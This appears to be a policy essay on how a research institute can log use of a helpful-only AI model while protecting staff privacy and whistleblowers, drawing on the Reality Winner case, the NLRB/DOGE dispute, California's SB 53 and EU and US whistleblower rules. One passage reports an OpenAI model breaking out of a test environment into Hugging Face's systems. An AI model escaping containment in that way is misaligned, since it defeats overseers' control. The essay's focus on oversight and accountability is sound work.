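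A filter could restore some of the scientists' privacy. Suppose they send 12,000 prompts a day and software flags one in 1,000 as possibly dangerous. A reviewer reads only those 12. But if the institute deletes unflagged text immediately, it can't later recover a dangerous prompt that the filter missed.

Free-text boxes also let users enter content in a log that is supposed to have none. After Flock's redactions, van Pelt found an entry in which somebody had pasted a whole record of a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into the case number field.

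Deleting the text after, say, 30 days limits how much a curious manager or a thief can read, but it also destroys evidence of misuse that is discovered late. The Georgia police chief's searches for one plate ran from October 2024 to at least August 2025, so a 30-day log would have held only a small part of the pattern. J.M. asked about searches that were more than four years old. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text after 30 days but keep the record of actions for several years, and to suspend deletion as soon as someone opens an investigation. Someone other than the director should control that suspension, because otherwise the director could wait for the evidence to be deleted.

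### Who keeps the key?

Pseudonyms don't protect people from a director who can open the table of names at will. The institute could encrypt the table and split the key among three people, such as its data protection officer, a staff representative and an outside auditor, so that any two of them can open it together. No keyholder could then open it alone, whether out of curiosity or under pressure from the director.

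Requiring two of the three keepers to agree before revealing a name can cause delay. If each keeper is available on 90% of days, at least two are available on about 97% of days, compared with 81% for a key that needs both of two people. That is good enough for reviewing last week's prompts, but too slow if somebody is copying the weights right now, so the software should be able to suspend an account by its code without anyone learning whose it is. Two keepers might also agree to a bad request, such as one to identify a whistleblower.

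The protections should differ between tiers. For the 600 scientists in tier 2, the institute could use pseudonyms, show reviewers only flagged prompts, and delete the text after 30 days. The 15 people in tiers 3 and 4 should appear under their own names, since a reviewer would recognise most of them. The institute should also keep the full text of their prompts to the helpful-only model. Before they accept access, it should tell them that they will have less privacy than their colleagues.

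## What happens to whistleblowers?

The 15 people who appear under their own names in the research institute's log are also the most likely to see the director misuse the model. If one of them reports the misuse, the director can use the list and the log to help work out who it was.

### Six suspects or 600

Suppose the director secretly has an engineer remove the model's refusals for a private client, and someone reports it anonymously to a regulator. The director can limit the suspects to people who could see the record of that fine-tuning run, so the whistleblower is harder to identify if all 600 scientists had access than if only six people did.

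A further clue helps the director much more when the group is small. Suppose the report reveals that its author was in the office on a Saturday when only 2% of staff were there. Among the 600, about 12 innocent scientists would also fit the clue, so a guess would be right about one time in 13. Among the six, there is a 90% chance that only the author fits. A vindictive director may not need the clue, because he could easily move all six to worse jobs, which would be impossible with 600.

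Investigators can use a log to narrow a leak to a few suspects, even if many people had access. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor with top-secret clearance at a US intelligence agency, printed a secret report and mailed it to a news outlet. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), an FBI agent's affidavit, describes how investigators found her. The outlet showed the agency a copy, and the pages looked folded, suggesting that somebody had printed them and carried them out of the building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. The agency checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. She confessed to the FBI on June 3, four days after the outlet first contacted the agency.

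Garrick says how many people printed the report but not how many could have read it, which was presumably a larger number. If so, the log was more useful than any access list in identifying Winner. She isn't typical of the people whom whistleblower laws protect, because she sent classified intelligence to journalists and admitted knowing that it could harm the United States. But the same two steps would identify an engineer who had sent a lawful report to a regulator, and would also subject five innocent colleagues to a search.

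### Fewer people to notice

A short list also means fewer witnesses. Suppose each person who sees the record of the director's fine-tuning run has a 5% chance of reporting it. If 600 people see it, somebody almost certainly will. If six people see it, the chance that anyone reports it is about 26%. Fear of exposure lowers that chance further, because each of the six knows there are only five other suspects. If that fear halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance that anyone does falls to 14%.

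These figures are invented, and they assume people decide independently. Six people the director picked for loyalty might all keep quiet. But most of the 600 scientists would see nothing odd in a fine-tuning record, while an engineer might recognise the problem at once.

The institute can avoid much of this loss because limiting who may operate the model doesn't require the same limits on who may read the records of its use. The institute could let only ten engineers fine-tune the model but let 30 other people read the log of runs, the approvals and the test results. Those readers couldn't alter the model or copy its weights. The institute would still have to restrict access to the helpful-only model's answers, since some may be dangerous to read.

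### A complaint about missing records

Good records can also help a whistleblower, as in a dispute at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles complaints about employers and unions. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, a member of the Board's IT staff, sent Congress a sworn statement about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative to modernise federal software and cut costs. His lawyers submitted it as Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

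Berulis alleged that DOGE staff arrived in early March and demanded accounts with almost unlimited power over the Board's cloud systems. When Berulis himself needed high-level access, he had to give a reason and get approval, and the access lasted an hour at most. He said a manager had passed on an order to keep no logs or records of the DOGE accounts' creation. The Board had safer roles designed for auditors, but nobody would discuss using those instead.

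Berulis said that over the following days he found a gap in the network records, monitoring tools that somebody had switched off, and about ten gigabytes of data leaving the network. He also reported that someone at a Russian internet address had tried to log in with one of the new accounts, apparently using the right password. He conceded that because so many records were missing, nobody could prove what data had left.

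Some evidence supports Berulis. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reported that internal documents corroborated his account and that 11 technical experts had reviewed it. Krebs on Security (2025) found that code the alleged DOGE accounts had downloaded was remarkably similar to a program by a DOGE employee. But the Board denied giving DOGE access and said there had been no breach, according to NPR (2025). Its officials later told government auditors that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, six weeks after the visit Berulis described.

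In *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), GAO found no sign-ins by the two DOGE staff assigned to the Board between April 16 and July 25, 2025. It didn't examine March because the Board's inspector general was already investigating the allegations. That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). So it remains unproven that DOGE took any data, or that anyone gave the order to keep no records.

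GAO also found that the Board had deleted the two staff members' accounts on its personnel systems in August 2025. As a result, GAO could no longer verify what those accounts had been able to do. The sign-in log for the main network accounts survived, so WIRED went too far, for the period GAO studied, in taking the deletions to mean that the records of what DOGE accessed were gone. Closing accounts when people leave is good practice, as long as the institution keeps a record of what the accounts could do.

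Other agencies have the same problem as the Board. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September, covers six of them. Four reported giving DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems, but didn't give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access. The other two didn't answer GAO's questions about which systems the teams could access.

Complete records might have settled the dispute at the Board within days, whichever side was right. The existing records were still useful. Berulis said that only three ordinary accounts had enough power to do what he had seen, and that close auditing had ruled out all three. A good log can therefore clear innocent staff as well as support an accusation.

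Under a rule requiring named authorisation, a whistleblower can simply report that an executive had no approval on file, rather than having to argue that the executive's access was excessive. The institute should also expect a dishonest director to order staff to stop logging, so its software should alert a board member or an outside auditor when anyone switches a log off.

### What California protects

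California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, protects some employees who report dangers that aren't illegal. It covers those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

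That term covers a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify. LawAI adds that the definition omits cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. An engineer who fears that the chief executive will use a model to hack rivals can't rely on this protection, though she could report the hacking once she had reason to believe it had broken a law.

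California protects all employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer's framework promises that only named people may use its helpful-only model, breaking that promise is a violation, and any employee can report it to the authorities with legal protection. Putting the access rules in the framework would therefore protect many more potential whistleblowers.

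The bill would not protect contractors. An analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among the changes to the bill, and LawAI notes that outside firms that test models have no protection from retaliation either. These omissions are serious because tens of thousands of contractors may work with a company's models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' complaints that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

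The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, according to LawAI. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53, takes in that much in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger threat. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

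A federal law could undo some of this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws.

### The EU and the US Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act on August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Before that, people who reported such breaches mostly had to rely on confidentiality, unless another EU law also applied. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects family members, which matters when two spouses work in the same industry.

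The directive is weak here because it only covers reports of breaches. Because of the AI Act's research exemption, an employee of the institute might report something alarming that breaks no rule in the Act. SB 53 probably wouldn't help her either, since it covers companies that train frontier models, not institutions that adapt them.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would let workers who suffer retaliation get their jobs back, along with double their lost pay, but it is still only a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes it as covering people who develop or deploy AI and reports that 22 groups supported it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action since the bill was referred to a committee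 on the day it was introduced.

The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for this standard with a recent example. An OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand, because such a break-in might not kill 50 people and there might have been no violation to report until it happened.

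In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues want stronger protections than any current proposal offers, but they considered the amendment the best chance of getting a vote.

### Is there much retaliation?

Sayidali and colleagues describe two cases at OpenAI. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

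Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the second case was retaliation, and two cases are too few to show how common retaliation is. Better figures may come from California. Starting in 2027, its attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised report on the disclosures that AI safety staff make under SB 53.

### Permission to look for the source

An institution could require independent approval before anyone searches its logs to identify a whistleblower. At the institute, the request could go to the outside auditor, or to two of the three people who hold the key to the scientists' pseudonyms. The approver would ask whether the law protects the disclosure and whether a narrower search would be enough. The approver would probably agree to the search in a case like Winner's, but should refuse if somebody had told a regulator about the director's private client. Automatic alarms for theft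 of the weights would keep running in either case.

This safeguard would help the 600 scientists most, because the director doesn't need a log to name the six people who knew about a fine-tuning run. But requiring approval could still prevent a check of those six people's emails, the second step of the Winner investigation, if the rule covers mailboxes and computers as well as the model's log.

A director could also disguise the search as routine security work. The log of reviewers' own searches would help reveal this if the auditor reads it. If, two days after a regulator asked about a file, a manager looked up everyone who had opened it, the timing would be suspicious. The log entry could also help the whistleblower in court, because it would show that her employer had tried to find out who made the report.

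SB 53's whistleblower chapter bans retaliation but doesn't limit searching logs to identify the person who made a report. In Britain, financial regulators have fined Jes Staley of Barclays for trying to identify a whistleblower.

### Reporting outside the building

Staff also need a way to report that doesn't pass through their employer's systems, since the employer may log a message sent from a work laptop. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal process, with monthly updates for the employee who reported and quarterly summaries for the company's officers and directors. An accused officer can't see the report. The process is useful when the problem is a careless manager, but an engineer who suspects the chief executive may not trust any process the company runs.

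Whistleblowers can already report outside their institutions. In California, the safety staff whom SB 53 protects may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), contractors and suppliers may use it as well as employees. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use it too, but European law probably would not get her job back if she were fired for reporting.

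Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to act on the reports it receives by demanding documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, getting access to those models, and imposing fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But LawAI found no clear mandate for California's attorney general to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law.

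An anonymous inbox can't hide a source whose report contains a detail that only six people knew. The regulator can help by requesting more records than it needs. If it requests the approvals for all 40 of the institute's fine-tuning runs that year, the director can't easily tell which run prompted the inquiry, and everyone who knew about any of them becomes a possible source. The regulator should also avoid showing the institute the original document, since a crease in the paper gave investigators their first clue about Reality Winner.

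### Standing access

The institute could give some safety staff and an outside auditor permanent permission to read its approvals, logs and test results. More people could then report misconduct, and there would be more suspects if someone did. If 14 such readers joined the six people who knew about the director's fine-tuning run, and each of the 20 had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would rise from 26% to 64%. Opening the run's record would also look less suspicious, because these readers would open records every day for their jobs.

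Auditors need permanent access because if they have to ask for it, they may arrive too late, as GAO did at the Labor Board. Existing arrangements give only partial access. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, and Anthropic chose to show METR an unredacted risk report, but these outsiders see only what they request or what the company offers.

An auditor with standing access still needs protection, because a company that can't find the source of a report can decline to renew the auditor's contract. The institute's board should therefore hire the auditor for a fixed term of several years, and any decision to end the contract early should go to the regulator with the reasons.
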